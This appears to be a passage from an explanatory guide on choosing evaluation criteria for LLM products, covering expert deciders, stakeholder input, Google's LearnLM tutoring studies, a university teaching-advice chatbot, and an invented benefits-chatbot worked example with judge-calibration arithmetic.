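A majority vote is quick, easy to explain and always produces a result when there are two options and an odd number of voters. It is reasonable for minor questions, such as whether a reply should open with a greeting. But the result doesn't show how divided the voters were. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* makes this point about raters who label comments as toxic or not. Two comments can receive the same majority label even though the raters were almost evenly split on one and agreed much more on the other.

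A majority can also outvote the people with the most at stake. If eight colleagues find a chatbot's tone friendly and the only wheelchair user on the team finds it condescending about disability, the vote is poor evidence of how other wheelchair users will react.

#### One named decider

In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar advise teams to start with a "benevolent dictator", a single domain expert who understands the users. Husain's original reason, as Willison (2024) summarizes it, is that one expert's scores are more consistent than those of several. The expert decides whether each output achieved the desired result and writes a critique explaining why, so that others can learn from the judgement. *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?*, from the same guide, adds that such an expert has knowledge that no rubric fully captures, and that even people inside a company find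 it hard to agree.

The decider can still take advice from others. Husain and Shankar accept that a large organization, or one that works across several cultures, may need more than one decider. If a team thinks it needs five experts to judge a single interaction, Husain and Shankar suspect that the product's scope is too broad. They present this as their opinion about what works in most cases.

Their argument for a single decider is strongest for a narrow product with an expert who knows its users well, especially if mistakes are easy to correct. A small team can then read outputs instead of holding meetings. The drawback is that the decider's blind spots become the product's. Suppose a company appoints an ambassador to judge pictures of Pakistan, and the ambassador fails every picture with a stray cat in it. A resident might pass all of those pictures just as consistently, so the company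 can't use consistency to decide which of them to appoint.

#### Splitting the construct or reporting groups separately

The nine colleagues wouldn't need to vote if they could measure all three constructs, which detect different faults. A team can also keep one construct and report the results separately for each group, for instance how often older and younger users find a chatbot patronizing.

This works best when the disagreement reflects a real difference between qualities or between people. It costs more, and each group's score is less precise because it comes from fewer people. It can also postpone the decision. If a new version is more useful but less grounded, or pleases younger users but annoys older ones, someone still has to decide whether to release it.

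A team can use different rules for different disagreements. For example, it might split a construct when people disagree about its meaning, let one expert decide the borderline cases under each part, and require the agreement of the people at risk before lowering a threshold for a serious harm.

### Who gets to decide

All of these rules depend on who takes part. The researcher who held the disambiguation session mentions only staff, but case-management software also affects the people whose cases it handles. If some of those people had taken part, groundedness might not have been the least rejected construct, because they might have objected that an answer can be faithful to a file that is wrong about them.

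People who are invited to the discussion may still have little influence. The same researcher called her work "95% communication" and said that people who communicate well win in the end. A team can reduce this advantage by collecting views before the discussion starts, as Qadri and colleagues did with individual comments and Bergman and colleagues did with ratings.

Recruitment involves a trade-off. Nguyen and colleagues invited any adult with experience of online media or AI so that no single group's view would count as definitive. As a result, their study included few people from some of the groups that erasure is said to harm, and only three of the 23 participants identified as Black. Bergman and colleagues heard more from each group by recruiting from four communities with a history of marginalization, but the resulting rules may not suit people outside those communities.

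A veto lets someone block a decision that most people support. Bergman and colleagues had separate reviewers check the rules against legal standards and human rights. They kept this feedback out of the published rules, which were meant to reflect what participants had said, but they argue that deferring to experts is sometimes necessary because people don't always hold the most ethical preferences. Participants may need a veto as well. A stakeholder can win the argument over what to measure and still have no effect on the product if, as in the case-management team, nobody will say whether it would be withdrawn for scoring badly.

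Participants may also be able to comment on a construct but not change it. Nguyen and colleagues describe their approach as instrumental, meaning that they consulted people to improve the definition but didn't give them authority over it. The researchers decided which suggestions became proposed refinements, and four of the six had helped write the original definition. One of those four checked whether apparent gaps were real or misunderstandings, but stayed out of the rest of the analysis to avoid biasing it. In *STELA*, participants didn't propose rules or choose the conversations.

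Nguyen and colleagues cite Johnson and colleagues' work as an example of stakeholders having full authority over a concept, but even there the researchers wrote the criteria and decided what to leave out. Full authority also takes more of stakeholders' time, and many may prefer to spend an hour giving comments. A team should at least tell participants in advance what they can change, and afterwards which of their suggestions it rejected and why.

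A construct chosen by a few people can spread to other organisations. *Desired behaviors* describes how Anthropic's researchers chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" in 2021 because the words were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what they wanted. Other companies then adopted the list with small changes. OpenAI replaced honesty with truthfulness, and DeepMind with correctness. These terms aren't equivalent, since someone who sincerely repeats a false rumour is honest but incorrect.

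Such choices are easier to revisit if the team writes down its reasons. The case-management researcher's team produced "AI performance metrics cards" that standardize definitions across its products, and she wanted a record of why the team had chosen each measure. If the team records on a card that it chose groundedness because the product managers understood it and few people objected, a caseworker who joins a year later can see that nobody claimed it measured whether the answers help caseworkers.

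## Teams that combined the sources: case reports and a worked example

Most accounts of how teams choose constructs come from interviews held afterwards. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, the first author, Annalisa Szymanski, instead joined the team it describes. Over 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, Szymanski observed the team for 70.8 hours, read its messages and documents, and interviewed the developers and several of the experts who helped them.

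### A chatbot for teaching advice

The team worked for a private American university, where a teaching centre employs consultants to advise lecturers. The centre wanted a chatbot that could give similar advice. Three developers built it, a scholar at the centre set the requirements, and the consultants served as domain experts.

The developers wanted examples of good advice to train and judge the chatbot. They hoped to record real consultations, but recording might have discouraged lecturers from coming. So they built a simulated lecturer, and 18 experts advised it in more than 130 typed conversations. The developers then generated 1,000 artificial conversations modelled on these, but had no time to check them directly before training the chatbot on them.

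To judge the chatbot, the developers drafted criteria from online guides to good practice. They found the draft too generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts heard how an LLM judge would use the criteria, edited the draft in a shared document, compared the judge's scores with their own opinions, and tried the chatbot.

The experts made mostly minor edits, clarifying wording, adjusting scales and adding context, but left the structure alone. That isn't good evidence that the draft was nearly right, because they couldn't change a criterion and immediately see new scores, so they couldn't tell whether a bigger change would help. Some were also confused about the task. They kept thinking about what they wanted from the chatbot, while the developers wanted to know whether the criteria captured it. One expert needed a while to work out "what we were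 actually evaluating", and another would have liked to see the criteria in advance.

The developers might have learned more by letting the experts digress, because a team can develop constructs from what experts want from a chatbot. For example, one consultant mentioned in an interview that lecturers sometimes come to consultants when they feel vulnerable and need confidentiality. A team could turn that into the criterion "suggests a private talk with a consultant when the lecturer fears for their job", which a general guide to teaching advice might well omit.

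#### Developers in place of experts

After the workshops, the team asked experts to rate the chatbot's replies, planning to compare their ratings with the judge's. An expert had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. This proved too tedious, so the developers took over the rating. They had more time and thought the workshops had taught them how experts would apply the criteria.

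The developers could probably still catch obvious mistakes. But the team had brought in experts because the developers didn't know enough about teaching, and four and a half hours of workshops can't have changed that much. For example, a lecturer might complain that students don't do the reading, and the chatbot might suggest a weekly graded quiz. A developer may see a specific, practical answer, while a consultant may think the chatbot should first have asked whether the lectures simply repeat the reading. The developer can apply the criterion "gives practical suggestions" correctly and still miss this problem.

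The substitution also affected the LLM judge, because the developers tried different prompts until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own. If the developers misjudged some of the advice, they may have tuned the judge to make the same mistakes, and its agreement with them would then seem to confirm their judgment. The study doesn't report how often developers and experts agreed. A team in this position could check with little effort by asking an expert to rate 20 of the same conversations without seeing the developers' ratings. At least half should be conversations the developers approved, because those will contain the problems they can't recognize. Anthropic considers a test well defined if two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict, and a developer who wants to stand in for an expert should have to meet a similar standard.

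#### Criteria that every reply meets

The developers also used the scores to decide which criteria to keep. "If most of the scores are perfect, maybe that criterion is not important," the technical lead said. They would then look for a criterion that distinguished their chatbot from the standard GPT model they were comparing it with.

This makes sense for choosing between models, because a criterion that both always meet doesn't help distinguish them. But the team also wanted to find replies that fell short of the experts' expectations, and some criteria matter because nearly every reply should meet them. For example, both models would probably get perfect scores for not telling a lecturer to discuss a student's disability in front of the class. If the team dropped that criterion, a later change to the prompt could introduce the fault without anyone noticing.

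Perfect scores can also have other causes. The sample may be too small to include a rare violation, the criterion may be so loose that anything meets it, or the judge may overlook violations. A developer can check for the last two by writing a few replies that clearly break the criterion and seeing whether the judge fails them.

Anthropic recommends separate tests for the two purposes. Capability tests cover things a system still does badly. Regression tests cover things it should keep doing well, so their pass rate should stay close to 100%. When the system reliably passes a capability test, the team can move it to the regression set. The university team could have done this with its perfect-score criteria instead of doubting their importance. Descript, whose agent edits videos, runs both kinds of test. Its product team defined the criteria under the headings "don't break things, do what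 I asked, and do it well", and people periodically check the LLM judges that apply them.

Szymanski's observation ended before the chatbot's release, so it is unknown whether the criteria predicted which advice lecturers would find useful. A company might also get less help from its experts. The consultants trusted the developers because both groups worked for the same university, and said they would have been less comfortable sharing their knowledge with a business.

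### LearnLM and the teaching rubric

Google's LearnLM project, which adapts the company's Gemini models for teaching, has had far more people and time, and has published several rounds of revision. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) describes the first. The team held workshops in the UK with 60 learners, mostly university students, and 34 educators, mostly secondary-school teachers. They also interviewed six teachers and academics, and team members pretended to be an AI tutor for three adults learning to program.

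The adults didn't want the tutor to reveal too much, because they took pride in solving problems themselves. The educators likewise said that a tutor shouldn't give solutions prematurely. Research on learning supported both, since people tend to learn more when they work with information than when they passively absorb it. With teachers as advisers, the researchers turned this into the criterion "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly". They grouped their criteria under five principles:

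- encourage active learning
- manage cognitive load, the amount a learner has to take in at once
- deepen metacognition, or learners' thinking about their own thinking
- stimulate curiosity
- adapt to the learner's goals and needs

Learners rated their own sessions, but educators rated the teaching, because learners can't always judge whether a tutor is accurate or teaches well. For each message, the educators first decided whether a teaching move, such as pointing out a mistake, was appropriate. They scored the move only if it was, so the tutor wasn't marked down for not correcting a learner who was right. During development, the researchers used LLM judges for quick feedback and human raters at the end of each round of training.

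Improving one quality sometimes seemed to harm another. Educators in the workshops had complained about AI tutors' "wall-of-text" replies, so the researchers made LearnLM's messages about 30% shorter than those of the ordinary Gemini model. Educators then rated LearnLM slightly lower for encouragement, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Jurenka and colleagues suspect brevity may have been one cause.

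The rule against giving away answers also had a limit. After feedback that earlier versions slowed and frustrated learners with unnecessary questions, the researchers deliberately made the tutor hold back less. Its score for not giving away answers fell, while its score for asking questions appropriately rose. A team trying to maximize every criterion would have undone this change.

#### Letting teachers define good teaching

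The project's second report, *LearnLM* (2024), stopped trying to define ideal tutoring for everyone. After hearing from schools, companies and government agencies, the researchers concluded that good behaviour varies too much with age, subject and culture, and that different settings may even need contradictory behaviour. Teachers and developers would instead write their own instructions for the model, which would learn to follow them even when a student tried to get around them. In effect, the researchers adopted "follows the teacher's instructions" as a construct for every product.

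Their evaluation only partly reflected this change. Educators compared how well the models followed instructions, but they also scored every conversation on 29 questions based on the same five principles. If a teacher tells the tutor to give quick answers so that pupils can check finished homework, a tutor that obeys will probably score badly on active learning. The researchers acknowledge that they need to work with more stakeholders to make sure the rubric suits all learners.

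Educators also played the students. In each of 49 scenarios, an educator played a written role and talked to two tutors, and other educators reviewed the transcripts. The paper gives the number of role-players as both 168 and 186, and the number of reviewers as both 228 and 248. The reviewers preferred LearnLM to all three competing models, but the role-players showed a clear preference for it only over GPT-4o.

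*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) reports a similar difference. The 189 role-playing educators rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally good at helping them reach their learning goal, while the 206 reviewers preferred Gemini. One participant would have loved ChatGPT-4o "as a lazy student" but, as a tutor, thought it was no good.

The researchers explain this as a conflict between what students find immediately helpful and what teaches them well. That is plausible, but the reviewers had filled in a 25-question rubric on teaching principles before they said which tutor they preferred, and this may have influenced their choice. Asking half of the reviewers for their preference first would test this. The role-players were also educators, so neither set of ratings came from students.

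### Tutors' edits as evidence

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a 2025 trial of LearnLM with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When students answered a question incorrectly, they got either a written hint or a chat. A human tutor wrote the messages in some chats. In others, LearnLM drafted them, and a tutor approved, edited or replaced each draft before the student saw it.

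The tutors left 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged and altered the other 926. A review of the changes found only five factual errors (0.1% of all drafts), but 44.3% of the changes (about 11% of all drafts) concerned pacing, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. Another 19.5% of the changes concerned persona or tone, such as emojis that one tutor found "a bit fake". A team that tested only accuracy would have found very few errors and missed the problems with pacing and tone.

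The tutors produced this evidence during their normal work, which avoids much of the tedium that the teaching centre's experts complained about. Each edit also provides a better version of the message. A team can compare the two versions to see what the tutor fixed, which might suggest a construct such as "moves on once the student has shown understanding". Approvals are weaker evidence, because a busy tutor may let a merely adequate draft through. Fourteen of the 17 tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was letting them help several students at once.

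Students who had chatted with the supervised LearnLM answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those who had chatted with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, so there may be no difference. Students saw only messages that tutors had approved or edited, so we can't tell from this result whether the edits helped.

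*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports on a larger trial, which measured learning over eight weeks among 1,763 students at 12 schools. Some of the students used a Gemini feature that grew out of LearnLM, and their maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to a control group. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%, much as the rubric recommends. But teachers also planned the lessons around it and led discussions, so the gain can't be credited to the questions alone, let alone to any single criterion. Students who were already strong in maths gained most, which is a reason to report results separately for weaker students.

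### A worked example: the benefits chatbot

The following case is invented. A city's chatbot advises residents on benefits in about 6,000 conversations a month. The team takes a random sample of 200 and asks two benefits officers to read them. In 30, the officers find that the chatbot left out a deadline the resident needed. In one of these, a woman asked how to appeal after the city refused her a housing payment. The chatbot explained the form clearly but didn't mention that she had to return it within a month.

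Three other problems come up:

- A developer notes that the chatbot asked someone for the size of their household twice. The team finds repeated questions in 18 conversations.
- A user complains, "It talks to me as if I'm cheating." Ten conversations have a similar tone, usually because of a warning about fraud.
- The legal department demands a disclaimer on every reply. Its lawyers explain that residents may rely on a promise of money that the city later refuses to pay. The team finds four such promises.

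To keep the arithmetic simple, no conversation has more than one of these problems. The users gave 19 thumbs-down, two of them for unrelated reasons.

| Problem | Conversations (of 200) | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Missing deadline | 30 | 2 |
| Repeated question | 18 | 9 |
| Accusing tone | 10 | 6 |
| Promised payment | 4 | 0 |

A team that ranked problems by number of complaints would start with the repeated questions and put deadlines third. But users notice a repeated question immediately, whereas the woman with the appeal has no reason to complain until the city rejects her form as late, and the residents who were promised money were probably pleased.

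Reading only the conversations with a thumbs-down wouldn't help either. Two of those 19 (11%) lack a deadline, compared with 15% of the whole sample, so the team would do slightly better by choosing conversations at random.

The problems also differ in the harm they cause. If 15% of conversations lack a deadline, that is 900 a month. With a sample of 200, the figure could plausibly be from about 640 to 1,240. If one in ten of those 900 residents misses the deadline and loses £400, residents lose £36,000 a month. The city could check that guess against its records of late applications. Repeated questions affect about 540 conversations a month, and at a minute each they waste nine hours of residents' time. The promises are rare, but someone might sign a lease because of one, so the team decides to work on deadlines and promises first.

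| Observation | Source | Construct | Definition | Instrument | Threshold | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on an appeal omits the one-month limit | Benefits officers | Complete deadlines | States every deadline for the step the user asks about | LLM judge with the officers' list of deadlines; officers read what it flags | 99% of replies where a deadline applies | Store deadlines with the rules that the chatbot retrieves |
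| Asks for household size twice | Developer | Use of earlier answers | Doesn't ask for a fact the user has already given, except to clear up a contradiction | LLM judge that reads the whole conversation | 95% of conversations | Save each answer and pass it to the model |
| "It talks to me as if I'm cheating" | User | Absence of suspicion | Doesn't suggest dishonesty unless something the user wrote points to it | Ten benefit claimants rate a monthly sample | Most raters object to no more than 2% of conversations | Reword the fraud warning |
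| Demand for a disclaimer | Legal department | No promised payments | Presents eligibility as an estimate and explains who decides | LLM judge; a lawyer reviews failures | No known failures at release | Use fixed wording for replies about eligibility |

The legal department had asked for a fix, a disclaimer on every reply, so the team needed to know why the department wanted it before defining a construct. The chatbot could still promise money in the sentence above the disclaimer, and the extra text might make deadlines harder to spot.

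The lawyers may also want to keep the fraud warning that users resent. The team should ask whether the law requires the warning in the chat or only on the application form. If the form is enough, the chatbot can drop the warning. Otherwise, residents can help choose a less accusatory version. If that fails, the team will need a rule for settling the disagreement.

The deadline threshold covers only replies where a deadline applies, for the same reason that LearnLM's raters first asked whether a teaching move was appropriate. If a deadline applies in 80 of the 200 conversations, the chatbot's 30 failures give a failure rate of 37.5%. If the team divided by all 200, the score could improve simply because fewer people asked about appeals that month.

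The team also has to check the judge. On the 80 relevant conversations, it flags 27 of the 30 faulty replies and five of the 50 good ones, so its coverage is 90% and its false failure rate is 10%. The judge can't confirm a 99% threshold alone, because it would pass only about 90% of replies even if all of them were right, so officers read the replies it flags. If 10 of 1,000 relevant replies still lack a deadline after the fix, the judge will flag about nine of them along with 99 good ones. The officers would then read 108 replies instead of all 1,000 to find those nine faults.

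### Agreement between sources

In *SPHERE*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 systems in which people work with AI, and they recommend combining evaluation methods to make conclusions more trustworthy. A second source adds less if it could be wrong for the same reason as the first. Suppose two benefits officers each overlook 20% of missing deadlines. If they do so through independent lapses of attention, both will overlook the same deadline in only 4% of cases (0.2²). If they both rely on a handbook that omits some deadlines, they will overlook the same 20%, and the second officer adds nothing.

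The developer's note and the users' thumbs-down on repeated questions support each other well, because the developer recognized the fault in the transcripts, the users were reacting to the conversation itself, and neither had heard from the other. But the deadline judge uses the officers' own list, so its agreement with them shows that it can apply the list, not that the list is complete.

The evidence about LearnLM's pacing also comes from fairly independent sources. Early feedback led the researchers to make the tutor ask fewer unnecessary questions, a role-playing educator later found it "too reticent" with answers, and Eedi's tutors kept speeding it up. These people saw different versions of the tutor in different settings, so they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. Their agreement is weaker evidence about other companies' AI tutors.

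Users' silence about missing deadlines, on the other hand, doesn't contradict the officers, because few of the users could have known that a deadline existed. Before a team counts a source's silence as disagreement, it should ask whether that source could have noticed the problem.

Sources can also agree because none of them can see the problem. In the benefits example, everyone worked from the same 200 conversations, so nobody could report a resident who gave up on the first screen because it was only in English. Similarly, a man who asks about housing support might get an accurate reply that never mentions a tax discount he could also claim. Neither he nor the developer knows the discount exists, the officers handle only housing, and the lawyers see no promise to object to, so all of them could approve the reply.

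To find such gaps, the team needs someone who starts from the resident's situation instead of the chatbot's answer. It could give an adviser from a local charity the facts of 40 cases, without the chatbot's replies, and ask what each person should claim. If the chatbot missed benefits that the adviser listed in several cases, the team should add a construct for mentioning other benefits the user probably qualifies for. None of the original four sources would have suggested this construct.
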